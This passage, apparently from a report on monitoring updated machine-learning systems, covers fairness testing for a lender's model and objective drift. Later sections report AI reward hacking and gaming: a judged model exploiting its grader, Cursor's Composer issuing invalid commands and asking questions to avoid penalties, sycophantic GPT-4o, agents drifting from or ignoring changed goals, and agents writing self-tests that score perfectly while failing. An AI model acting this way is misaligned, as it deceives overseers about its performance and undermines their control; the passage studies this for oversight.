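The lender tolerates gaps of up to 5 points, so it needs a test that reports only larger ones. Chugg and colleagues split the starting capital between two betting games, one for each direction of the gap, and subtract the tolerance from every difference. The test reports a breach when the capital in either game reaches 40 times its starting amount. If the true gap is 10 points, this takes at least 800 bets on average, or about four weeks, because only the 5 points above the tolerance count as evidence.

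The limit on false alarms still holds when the model or the applicants change during the test, as long as the gap stays within the tolerance throughout. An alarm shows that the gap exceeded the tolerance at some point, but not that the current version of the model caused it. The test can also miss a gap that closes or changes direction. As with the earlier betting tests, a lender that monitors for years should start a new test at intervals.

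The researchers tried the betting test on data about credit defaults, health insurance and the US census, using models that violated equal opportunity. They compared it with a conventional test repeated on successive batches. Without a correction for repeated testing, the conventional test was occasionally faster, but only with a false alarm rate above 50%. With a correction, it was usually slower than the betting test. When they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, the corrected conventional test sometimes exceeded its permitted false alarm rate, while the betting test did not.

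The test also works on unrepresentative samples if the auditor knows how likely each kind of case was to be sampled. Rarely sampled cases then get more weight, as refused applicants would in a test of equal opportunity. But large weights force the bettor to make smaller bets, so the test takes longer.

### When decisions change the applicants

A betting test accumulates evidence about the past, but the lender may want to know how large the gap between groups is now. The current gap is hard to estimate when the lender's own decisions change the people it will assess later. In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) study a simulated bank where repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by 1 point and defaulting lowers it by 1. After every application, their monitor estimates the current difference between two groups' average scores.

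They explain the method with a coin whose chance of landing heads rises by a known amount after each head and falls by the same amount after each tail. No two consecutive tosses have the same chance of heads, so a plain average would mix different coins. Because the changes are known, the monitor can subtract from each result all the changes that came before it. The average of these corrected results estimates the coin's original chance of heads, and adding back all the changes so far gives the current chance:

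current estimate = average of (result − changes before that result) + all changes so far

At the bank, a repaid loan raises the average score of a group with N members by 1/N, and a default lowers it by 1/N. With credit scores from 0 to 10 and the lender's number of applicants, the monitor's 95% margin on the difference between the groups' average scores would be about 2.8 points after a week and 0.4 after a year. The margin is wide because it relies on few assumptions about how the scores are distributed.

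In the simulations, the monitor's intervals matched the true difference throughout. A policy that maximised only the bank's reward led to a smaller difference in scores between the groups over time than a policy that also enforced equal opportunity. Giving more loans to people likely to default can lower their group's average score, so a policy that treats groups equally in each round can still increase inequality between them.

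The monitor depends on knowledge of how every decision changes the population. A real lender may know how a credit bureau updates scores, but not how a refusal affects who applies next year. The simulation also shows repayments immediately, whereas a real lender waits months to see them.

Long-run predictions require some assumption of this kind. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, give the example of a coin that has landed tails every time so far. It may do so forever or switch permanently to heads tomorrow, and no amount of past data can rule out the switch. They also distinguish between a monitor that is probably right at any given moment and one that, like a confidence sequence, is probably right at all moments at once. Henzinger and colleagues' monitor offers only the first, weaker guarantee.

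### How gaps moved in hospitals and property taxes

Davis and colleagues measured how fairness changed over a decade at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained models on operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The data covered 1.7 million operations. The team left one set of models unchanged and adjusted each model in the other set whenever the ADWIN detector detected that its predicted risks had become less accurate across all patients. The mortality model needed two adjustments, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six.

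*Fairness drift*, a change in the gaps between groups after release, occurred both in models that were updated and in those that were not. In the frozen pneumonia model, accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients. Updating improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap that had opened. The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three frozen models. Updating returned it almost to its original size for readmission and slowed its growth for mortality. For pneumonia, the statistical test showed no effect of updating on the gap, although the paper's discussion describes some improvement.

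Calibration moved in the opposite direction. The frozen pneumonia model's predicted risks became less accurate for men, while their accuracy for women stayed stable, so the calibration gap narrowed. Updating helped men more than women and left a wider gap than the frozen model had in later years. A lender that looked only at the gap would prefer the frozen model, although that model served men worse and women no better. The lender therefore needs to see each group's results as well as the gap.

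Men had about ten times as many operations as women, so their results dominated the overall calibration that triggered the updates. The lender has a similar imbalance, with nine other applicants for every member of the smaller group. But the hospital updates only adjusted the predicted risks, while the lender refits its whole model, which could change the gaps between groups more. The study was exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single trend.

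Gaps between groups can change even when a system's outputs stay the same. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studied property assessments in Cook County, Illinois, which determine how much tax homeowners pay. The county had long assessed cheap homes at a higher share of their market value than expensive ones. It introduced a machine-learning system in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. Assessments stayed fixed between reassessments.

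Liu measured unfairness by how the ratio of assessed value to sale price changed as the price rose. A slope of zero is fair, and a negative slope means cheap homes are over-assessed. In Chicago, the slope was about −0.43 before the reform, and the new system cut it by about half. The average error in assessed values fell from 40% to 28%. In the northern suburbs, assessments were already fairly accurate, and the slope barely changed.

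Assessments in the southern suburbs started out as unfair as Chicago's, but the new system made no detectable difference to the slope there. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. This made cheap homes less over-assessed and improved the slope from −0.46 to −0.38 before the county changed any assessments. The price rises then stalled in 2023, just as the new system took effect, so its values were too high in the neighbourhoods where prices had risen fastest.

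The system appeared to improve fairness in Chicago but not in the southern suburbs, so an audit of only one area would have been misleading. Liu's explanation for the difference is plausible but not fully proven, and the Chicago result just misses significance at the usual 5% level in one of the main analyses.

Liu argues that audits should follow market changes rather than a fixed schedule. New York City, by contrast, requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools every year, regardless of what has changed since the last one. Under Liu's approach, the lender could schedule an extra fairness check when input tests show that incomes or applications have changed much more in one group than in another.

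### Whether an update narrowed the gap

The lender can also use its frozen reference model to check whether updates have narrowed the gap. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, tested how reliable such comparisons are. For each period, they subtracted the frozen model's absolute gap from the updated model's, then averaged the differences.

Ignoring the direction of the weekly gaps biases their average upward. If two groups truly have equal approval rates, chance produces positive gaps in some weeks and negative gaps in others, and these cancel on average only if the signs are kept. With the lender's weekly numbers, a model with no true gap would show an average gap of about 3 points once the signs are removed. Pooling a year of decisions before removing the sign would lower the expected figure to about 0.4 points, although real gaps in opposite directions could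 then cancel.

The bias is largest for the model with the smaller gap, so it can hide harm from an update. In one of Ceross and Zhu's examples, the frozen model has no gap and the updated model has a 5-point gap. With 500 cases from one group and 2,000 from the other in each period, the estimated increase averages only 3.05 points. Adding more periods makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error. In 2,000 simulated audits, a standard 95% interval contained the true 5-point increase only 12% of the time. The interval still correctly showed an increase in 58% of the audits.

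The statistical method can also change an audit's conclusion. Ceross and Zhu compared two intervals based on the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the audit data and recalculating the result. A *percentile interval* covers the middle 95% of the recalculated results, and a *basic interval* reflects that range around the original estimate, keeping the same width. In another 2,000 simulated audits, they looked for changes of more than half a percentage point in the gap between groups' true-positive rates, which is used to assess equal opportunity.

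| Interval | Contained the true change | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92.2% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 84.6% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |

The basic interval gave more answers, but about 10% of them were wrong, compared with about 4% for the percentile interval. Thirteen of its wrong answers were that updating had reduced the gap when it had not. A lender that chose the method after seeing the results could pick the one with the more favorable result, so it should decide in advance which method to use and the smallest change that matters. These simulations covered only one kind of model, so the error rates are a poor guide to other systems.

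Ceross and Zhu also show that whether updating a model narrows or widens a gap between groups can depend on how the audit weights its records. In census data on employment, updating narrowed the gap in false-positive rates between Black and White people by 0.7 points when every record counted equally. When they weighted the records to represent the population, updating widened the gap by 0.5 points. The false-positive rate for Black people rose in both cases, even though the gap narrowed in the first.

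### Updates that keep the gap unchanged

An auditor could instead work out before an update which new models would preserve the current approval gap between groups. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) develops a theory of such audits. The auditor sees a sample of the current model's decisions and knows what kinds of model the owner may use next. The auditor then has to find one permitted model with about the same gap in a weak audit, or all such models in a strong audit.

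The amount of data needed depends on how flexible the permitted models are. Flexibility is commonly measured by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that a class of models can label in every possible way. Ajarra and Basu propose an *SP dimension* (for statistical parity), which counts labellings as the same if they produce the same gap between the groups' approval rates. With two people from one group and one from the other, there are eight ways to approve or refuse them but only five possible gaps. The required sample grows roughly in proportion to the SP dimension and to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error in the gap. If the permitted models have an infinite VC dimension, no finite sample is enough.

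To guarantee an error of at most 5 points with 95% confidence across 1,000 possible models, the formula requires about 86,000 decisions, or 43 weeks of the lender's applications. A normal approximation with a Bonferroni correction suggests that about nine weeks would be enough to measure all 1,000 gaps that precisely, so the formula is very cautious. For tests with 1,000 samples, the summary table lists errors in the estimated gap of 2.3 points on criminal-justice data and 0.8 points on student data, but the text gives errors below 0.5 points.

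This approach could help the lender write a change plan that permits only models expected to keep the approval gap steady. But versions B and C in the earlier example have the same approval gap and differ greatly in who gets a loan. The gap can also change after release if different people apply, as the property-tax study shows.

### Missing group data

All these methods require the lender to know which group each applicant belongs to. EU law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, and applicants may decline to give it. If 60% of applicants answer, the weekly margin of error on the approval gap grows from 7.3 to 9.4 percentage points. The estimate may also be biased if the people who answer differ from those who don't. The lender should at least ask before it decides on an application, so that a rejection cannot influence who answers.

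Some organisations guess people's groups from names or addresses, but wrong guesses usually make gaps look smaller. Suppose a method correctly identifies 80% of the smaller group and wrongly places 5% of everyone else in it. Because the other applicants far outnumber the smaller group, only 64% of the people the method assigns to that group belong there. If the errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions, a true gap of 8 points appears as 4.9, which falls below the 5-point limit. The lender can correct for this if it knows the error rates, for example from applicants who stated their group, but the correction also widens the margin of error.

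Where the law allows the lender to hold data on group membership, a separate compliance team could keep it and report only the gaps between groups. The learning system would then have no access to the group labels.

### Overlapping groups

A model can treat women and men equally overall, and the smaller group and everyone else equally overall, while disadvantaging women in the smaller group. Suppose half of each group are women, and the lender approves applicants at these rates:

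| | Women | Men | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller group | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Everyone else | 51.1% | 48.9% | 50% |
| All applicants | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Comparing groups by one characteristic at a time shows no gap, so the lender also has to check combinations, such as women under 25. But women are the smaller group, with only about 100 applying each week, and the margin of error on the gap between them and all other applicants is about 10 percentage points. If 10% of these women are under 25, the margin for those ten is about 31 points, and the lender would need about 39 weeks of applications to reduce it to 5 points.

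Chugg and colleagues' test can cover several groups without comparing every pair. With four groups in a fixed order, it runs three games, one for each pair of neighbouring groups. This is enough because, if the approval rates are not all equal, at least one neighbouring pair must differ. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, the test raises an alarm only when the capital in one of the games reaches 60, instead of the 20 required for a single game.

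Making more comparisons cannot make up for having too few people in a group. Davis and colleagues could compare only Black and White patients by race because the other groups were too small. Their data include about 11,400 operations on Native American and Alaskan Native patients after 2013, or roughly 290 a quarter. At the overall death rate of 1%, that would mean about three deaths a quarter. For groups this small, the lender needs to measure over longer periods and review individual files, and it should report "not enough data" instead of "no gap found".

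### Which metric a rule requires

A rule such as "do not discriminate" doesn't specify any of these metrics. Demographic parity is easy to monitor and doesn't rely on outcomes that may reflect past discrimination. Critics object that it ignores differences in people's ability to repay, and a lender can satisfy it by approving the wrong members of a group, as version C does. Equal opportunity avoids that objection by comparing people who would repay, but the lender can estimate it only from a small sample.

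Calibration appeals to lenders because it makes a 10% risk mean the same for everyone, but on its own it allows severe discrimination. In the earlier example, 19% of the smaller group would default. A model that scored all 200 members at 19% would be perfectly calibrated for that group, but a lender with a 15% cut-off would refuse every one of them.

*Conditional statistical parity* is a compromise that requires equal approval rates among people who are alike in certain legitimate respects, such as income. People then disagree about which respects are legitimate. If the smaller group earns less because of past discrimination, comparing only people with equal incomes hides part of the inequality.

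Even with an agreed metric, a rule can compare groups by the difference between their rates or by the ratio. Under the four-fifths rule, long used in American employment cases, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Approval rates of 40% and 50% just satisfy the four-fifths rule but break the lender's 5-point limit. Rates of 6% and 10% are within the 5-point limit but fail the four-fifths rule.

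A rule can also apply either to the decisions a system has made or to its underlying tendency, a distinction that Cano and colleagues make precise. Suppose the lender's approval gap over the last four weeks was 5.6 points. The lender's written limit of 5 points applies to the measured gap, so the lender has to act, and no statistical test is needed. A regulator that had to prove a discriminatory tendency would need more data, because the 95% interval for the model's underlying gap runs from about 1.9 to 9.3 points and so includes values below the limit.

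## Detecting when the measured target departs from the real goal

All the checks so far take the lender's targets as given. But a model can keep improving on its training target while the lender's business does worse. This is objective drift. An update gate that tests candidates on the same target will approve every step of it, because each candidate scores higher.

### How a better score can lose money

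The lender wants borrowers who repay in full, but it takes 12 months to find out who they are. Suppose it trains the model on a faster proxy, which is whether the borrower makes the first payment, due after 30 days. This is sensible at release, when half of the borrowers who miss the first payment later default, compared with about 8% of those who make it.

Over many updates, the model gets better at finding people who make the first payment. People who borrow a lot relative to their income rarely miss it, because they can pay it out of the loan. They often have trouble repaying later, but the proxy doesn't record that, so the model approves more and more of them.

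| Per 1,000 loans | At release | After a year of updates |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who miss the first payment | 40 | 20 |
| Defaults among them within 12 months | 20 | 10 |
| Borrowers who make the first payment | 960 | 980 |
| Defaults among them within 12 months | 80 | 120 |
| Total defaults | 100 | 130 |
| Average profit per loan | €70 | €1 |

Missed first payments have halved, but the lender's profit has almost disappeared. By the time the first 1,000 of these loans have matured, the lender has made another 52,000 like them. Together they earn about €3.6 million less than they would have at the old default rate.

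### When optimizing a proxy starts to do harm

An imperfect proxy can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the goal plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so choosing the highest scores still picks the best cases.

Random errors needn't reverse progress either. If the goal and the proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed, selecting for a higher proxy still improves the goal, though by less than the scores suggest:

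expected gain in goal = gain in proxy × variance of goal / (variance of goal + variance of errors)

The goal gets worse only if the proxy's errors are related to the goal. Something must raise the proxy while lowering the goal, as large loans do at the lender, and the model has to find it.

Models often improve on both the proxy and the true reward at first. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point beyond which further optimization of the proxy lowers the true reward the *hacking threshold*, and proves that under certain conditions there is at most one such point. A good first few months therefore do not show that a proxy is safe. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists other patterns that are possible under other conditions, including an immediate decline and a decline followed by an improvement.

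In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed a rise and fall in language models. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer medical questions. A cheap language model judged each answer against a list of criteria, and its scores served as the reward. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one that cost 20 times as much graded Qwen3-8B's answers to 1,000 difficult medical prompts from a separate benchmark.

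Both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen below that by step 600, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

The team bases its conclusion on the direction of the two curves, not the distance between them. A judge that always scores too high by the same amount cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. But the stronger judge is also a language model, and its errors could change as the answers change.

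Yang and colleagues tried to prevent the decline by leaving out a random part of the criteria at each training step, so that no single shortcut worked every time. With about half of the criteria left out, the stronger judge's average score over the last 200 steps was 30.1% instead of 28.2% in medicine and 57.4% instead of 50.4% in science. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar limit to repeatedly retraining the judge on fresh human feedback, which slows the decline but helps less with each round. Neither remedy removes the need for an independent check, which in Yang and colleagues' experiment would have led the team to keep the version from step 240.

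### Three ways a proxy and a goal come apart

The link between proxy and goal can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose the lender starts texting borrowers two days before the first payment is due. Missed first payments fall from 40 to 20 per 1,000 loans because forgetful borrowers now pay on time, as do some who will default later. The proxy improves as much as it does in the table, but total defaults stay at 100. A recession that reaches borrowers in their sixth month would instead raise defaults without changing first payments.

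The owner's goal can also change while the metric stays the same. Suppose a new rule allows lenders to grant a loan only if the borrower can repay it without borrowing elsewhere. The model still selects applicants who are likely to make their first payment, and first payments still predict defaults as well as before, so no analysis of default records will reveal the problem. The lender needs somebody to compare its list of goals with its list of metrics, for example every quarter and after every change in law or policy. Each review takes a few hours of senior staff time, and a quarterly schedule can leave a mismatch unnoticed for up to three months.

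Each cause needs a different response. If the model has exploited the proxy, the lender should restore an earlier version and change the training target, or the next updates will repeat the damage. In the text-reminder case, a rollback would not help, and the lender needs a new proxy or a new estimate of how well the old one tracks the real goal. If the goal itself has changed, the lender needs a new metric, and possibly a new assessment if the change alters the system's purpose.

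### Comparing the proxy with the slow outcome

The lender can check whether the proxy still predicts what it used to. It takes matured loans from before it began training on the proxy and fits a regression of 12-month default on the first payment:

predicted default rate = 8.3% + 41.7 points if the borrower missed the first payment

The lender then keeps this equation fixed, because refitting it on recent loans would hide the drift, as a rolling reference does. As each week's loans mature, it subtracts the predicted number of defaults from the actual number. These differences, called *residuals*, average zero as long as the proxy has the same relationship to defaults as it did at the start.

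For the loans made after a year of updates, the equation predicts 980 × 8.3% + 20 × 50%, or about 92 defaults. The lender counts 130. The excess of 38 is more than four standard errors, so one week of loans is enough to detect it. If the drift builds gradually, the lender can run CUSUM on the residuals, as it does on error rates. After the text reminders, the excess is only about 8 defaults a week, and the lender needs about nine weeks of loans for an 80% chance of detecting it. A monitor that tracks only the default rate would never react to the reminders, because the default rate hasn't changed.

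Checking the residuals takes almost no extra work because the lender already records these outcomes, but the first result arrives 12 months after the loans are made. A second equation for six-month defaults halves the delay. If the extra defaults follow the usual timing, one week's loans then show an excess of about three standard errors. But a model that has learned to pick people who pay early may well pick people who default late, so the lender should keep the 12-month check too.

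A related warning sign is a weaker association between the two measures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to record the proxy score and an expert's judgement of each item at the start. If the association later weakens while the average proxy score rises, the original evidence for trusting the proxy no longer holds. At the lender, the correlation between missed first payments and defaults falls from 0.27 to 0.16. But it would also fall to 0.20 if missed payments halved and the equation still held perfectly, because rare events correlate weakly with other variables. The residuals are easier to interpret because they would stay at zero in that case.

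### Keeping some applicants on an old version

Residuals show that the proxy no longer tracks the goal, but not whether the model's updates are the cause. To find out, the lender can have the frozen reference model decide a random 5% of applications, as described earlier. If the live model has exploited the proxy, the borrowers it approved default more often than the equation predicts, while those the frozen model approved do not. Causes outside the model, such as text reminders or a recession, affect both groups.

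A *long-term holdout* keeps a randomly chosen group of people on the old version of a model for months or years. When someone in that group applies for a second loan, the lender uses the same model as before, so the lender can also see slow effects, such as customers who gradually fall into debt. An *A/B test* also assigns people to versions at random, but it usually ends within days or weeks, before such effects appear.

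The frozen model's group yields about 50 loans a week. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing its 10% default rate from the live model's 13%, the lender needs about 17 weeks of loans, or about ten weeks if it compares residuals instead of default rates. The loans then take 12 months to mature, so the lender has its answer after 14 to 16 months. A holdout of 20% would reduce the 17 weeks to about five, but the loans would still take 12 months to mature.

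The holdout's cost depends on how good the updates are. If they raise profit by €10 a loan, the lender forgoes about €500 a week. In the example, the old model is better by €69 a loan, so the holdout saves the lender money. A holdout cannot reveal a fault that the frozen version already had, and the lender can't keep people on a version that breaks the law.

### Metrics the learner does not optimize

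A *guardrail metric* is a quantity that the owner monitors but does not use in training. The lender could track the share of loans that exceed three months of the borrower's income, which it knows on the day of the decision. If this share rises from 10% to 15%, the change is about five standard errors in one week's loans, so the lender can detect it a year before anything appears in the residuals. The calculation takes very little compute.

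The difficulty is predicting what the model will exploit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines why language models trained on human preferences tend to become *sycophantic*, agreeing with users even when the users are wrong. It proves that more optimization increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are over-represented among the answers that score highest before training. The lender can similarly check whether large loans are more common among the applicants the proxy ranks highest than among all applicants. If they are, further training will probably increase the share of large loans, and loan size belongs on the list of guardrails.

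Meta applies this idea to the chat models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The models learn mainly from a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which answers human annotators would prefer. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta compares features such as length and emoji use in high-scoring and low-scoring answers to detect when style alone earns a higher score. Meta tested each new version against the current one for seven days, typically with 10% of traffic on each. One measure was *engagement depth*, the average amount of activity among people who used the characters.

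Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement. The exception was version 12, which saw engagement depth fall by 2.9%. On prompts from ordinary users, the reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, it did so only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had exploited weaknesses in the reward model. Meta now treats a large difference between the two rates as a warning and aims to keep the share of a new version's answers that the reward model scores higher below 65%.

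Capping a candidate's score is unusual but sensible when the score comes from a model that the candidate can exploit. However, the 65% figure is based on only one failure. Emoji use rose sharply in both versions 11 and 12, but version 11 raised engagement depth by 18.2%, so a guardrail on emojis would have flagged version 11, one of the best releases, along with version 12, the worst. Engagement is itself only a proxy for whether the characters benefit people, which these tests don't measure.

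A metric stops being a guardrail once the lender adds it to the training target. The same happens more slowly if the lender tests many candidate models and keeps choosing the one that scores best on it.

### Reading a random sample by hand

Guardrails cover only the harms somebody thought of, but a person who reads whole files can notice a pattern nobody planned to measure. Suppose a credit officer reads 50 randomly chosen approvals a week, without seeing the model's scores, and judges whether each borrower can afford the loan. At half an hour per file and €40 an hour, the review costs €1,000 a week. If the share of unaffordable loans jumps from 8% to 20%, one week's sample is usually enough to detect it. Detecting a rise from 8% to 11% takes about 14 weeks.

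The sample has to be random, because the rate among files that looked suspicious is a poor guide to the rate among the rest. The officer's standards may also drift. To check this, the lender can mix in files from earlier years, with the dates removed, and see whether the officer still gives the same verdicts. When the loans mature, it can also check how well the verdicts predicted defaults.

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) directly measures how far a proxy has departed from the real goal using the *false-pass rate*, which is how often an automatic judge passes work that has failed. The lender can combine the verdicts with the proxy in a similar way. After 30 days, it can calculate the share of loans judged unaffordable whose borrowers still make the first payment. If that share rises, the proxy is missing more of the loans that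 an expert considers unaffordable.

Human readers can also tell whether an output has improved in substance or only in wording. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports a case in which a change to a system's prompt raised the measured quality of its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had only learned to imitate the expected wording, and it identified defects no more precisely than before.

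### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A manual check helps only if its result can stop a release. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI had trained, tested and released this version as it had several earlier updates, so the model was not learning continuously. But the case still shows how a training signal can depart from its owner's goal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a detailed account.

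The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. They were intended partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and one added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy, since users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

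The new version did well in most of OpenAI's tests on stored prompts, including those of its behaviour. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's release tests specifically tracked sycophancy, and the hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it either, as some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

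The A/B tests were a poor safeguard because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had trained the model to improve. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A longer test would help if people grow tired of flattery, but if they keep enjoying it, only a measure that doesn't depend on their approval can reveal the problem, such as a test of whether the model corrects a user's mistake.

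After the full release, OpenAI needed about two days of monitoring to establish that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that same night, then rolled back the release, which took about 24 hours. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. This account is OpenAI's own and gives no figures for any of the tests.

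### Cursor's models that learn from live feedback

The coding company Cursor comes much closer to continuous learning. SpaceX bought it in August 2026 and renamed its app Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The accounts of Cursor's training methods are older and come from Cursor itself.

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability p of acceptance, showing it earns on average

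0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's Tab model therefore gains from a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones. Neither figure measures whether the accepted code was good.

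*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks. Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours, after testing it for serious regressions. In A/B tests, the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The company does not report margins of error or how long the tests ran.

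Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards. One involved the commands it issues to use tools, for example to open a file. Cursor at first discarded every training example with an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

The other exploit was harder to recognise. Composer could not lose reward for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Asking is often right, so no single conversation would have looked wrong. Cursor noticed because it also monitored how often Composer made edits, and this rate was falling steeply. The rate stabilised after Cursor changed the reward. The edit rate served as a guardrail metric, and it had to show the problem quickly. With a new version every five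 hours, a check that takes 12 months would come some 1,750 updates too late.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users have work to do and react when the model fails. This is plausible for faults that users notice quickly, and Composer usually received its feedback within an hour. But if a security flaw is found six months later, the model has already been rewarded for the code that contains it.

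### Agents that drift from a written goal

Language-model agents can depart from their goals without any training, because of what they read during a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions, while news articles and emails pushed it towards the other goal. No stock served both goals, so every purchase showed which one the agent was following.

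The drift score compares each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure. If an agent put 80% of its budget into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. Average scores over 20 pairs of runs per condition ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents with a plainly worded profit goal, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those with a plainly worded emissions goal. More forceful instructions lowered the scores significantly.

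Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models from 2025. Apart from minor fluctuations, the newer models kept to their goal for all 30 steps, and only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. When the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In some other runs with an inherited history, models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they already held, which an audit of new purchases alone would have missed.

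Another of their tests resembles a change in the owner's goal. After 15 steps, the researchers changed the agent's instructions from maximizing profit to minimizing emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Each condition had only ten runs, and a smaller experiment in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect of an inherited history depends heavily on the setting.

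These results matter for any system that passes its notes or history to its successor, because the successor can inherit a departure from the goal that no one trained into it. If the lender used such an agent to review applications, it could start the agent with a clean history after each policy change. It could also follow the design of these experiments and write a few dozen test applications on which the old and new policies require opposite decisions. The two policies agree on most ordinary applications, so an agent that ignored the change would still look correct.

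## Whether a system can judge its own updates

Most of the checks described so far need staff time, outside data or an old model kept running for comparison. A system that could reliably judge its own updates would rely much less on all three.

### The case for self-audit and the conflict of interest

Speed is the most obvious advantage. At half an hour per file, a credit officer would need 1,000 hours to review one week's 2,000 applications, while software can score them all with both the current model and the proposed update in seconds. When a system gets a new version every five hours, as Cursor's Composer does, people have no time to write new tests for each release.

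A self-audit can also cover every application instead of a sample, and it can add tests as the system's behaviour changes. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* that self-written tests are attractive because nobody can rewrite a complete specification after every edit.

The system also has access to information that an outside tester lacks: the scores behind each decision, the training records and the size of every parameter change. A tester who submits applications to the lender's model sees only approvals and refusals, and so would miss an update that moves hundreds of applicants close to the cut-off without changing any decision.

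The drawback is that when a system writes both the model and its tests, it can raise the test score by making the tests easier instead of improving the model. This can happen by accident. Suppose the lender's system treats a partner's monthly incomes as annual ones. If it builds its test cases from the same records, the tests contain the same error, and a model that has learned the error passes them.

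### Agents that wrote their own tests

Guo and colleagues measured how far scores from self-written tests can differ from real performance. They had language models write programs that play five Atari video games. Each run started with a weak program and an initial set of tests, and lasted ten rounds. In each round, the model read the code, the test results and any earlier feedback, then submitted a new program and new tests. The tests produced a self-score between 0 and 1.

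The team measured real performance separately, in 30 complete games that the models never saw. These games included changes in how the game responds, such as sometimes repeating the player's previous action. The table shows the results for programs written by GPT-5.5.

| Game | Random play | Human player | GPT-5.5's final program | Its self-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 7.4 | 1.00 |
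| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21.0 | 1.00 |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,669 | 272 | 1.00 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 879 | 1.00 |

All 35 combinations of seven models and five games ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, but in 15 of them the final program scored below random play. Six of the 15 were in Pong, where the lowest possible score is −21 and random play gets −20.7, so those programs were only slightly worse than random. Five of the other nine scored no points.

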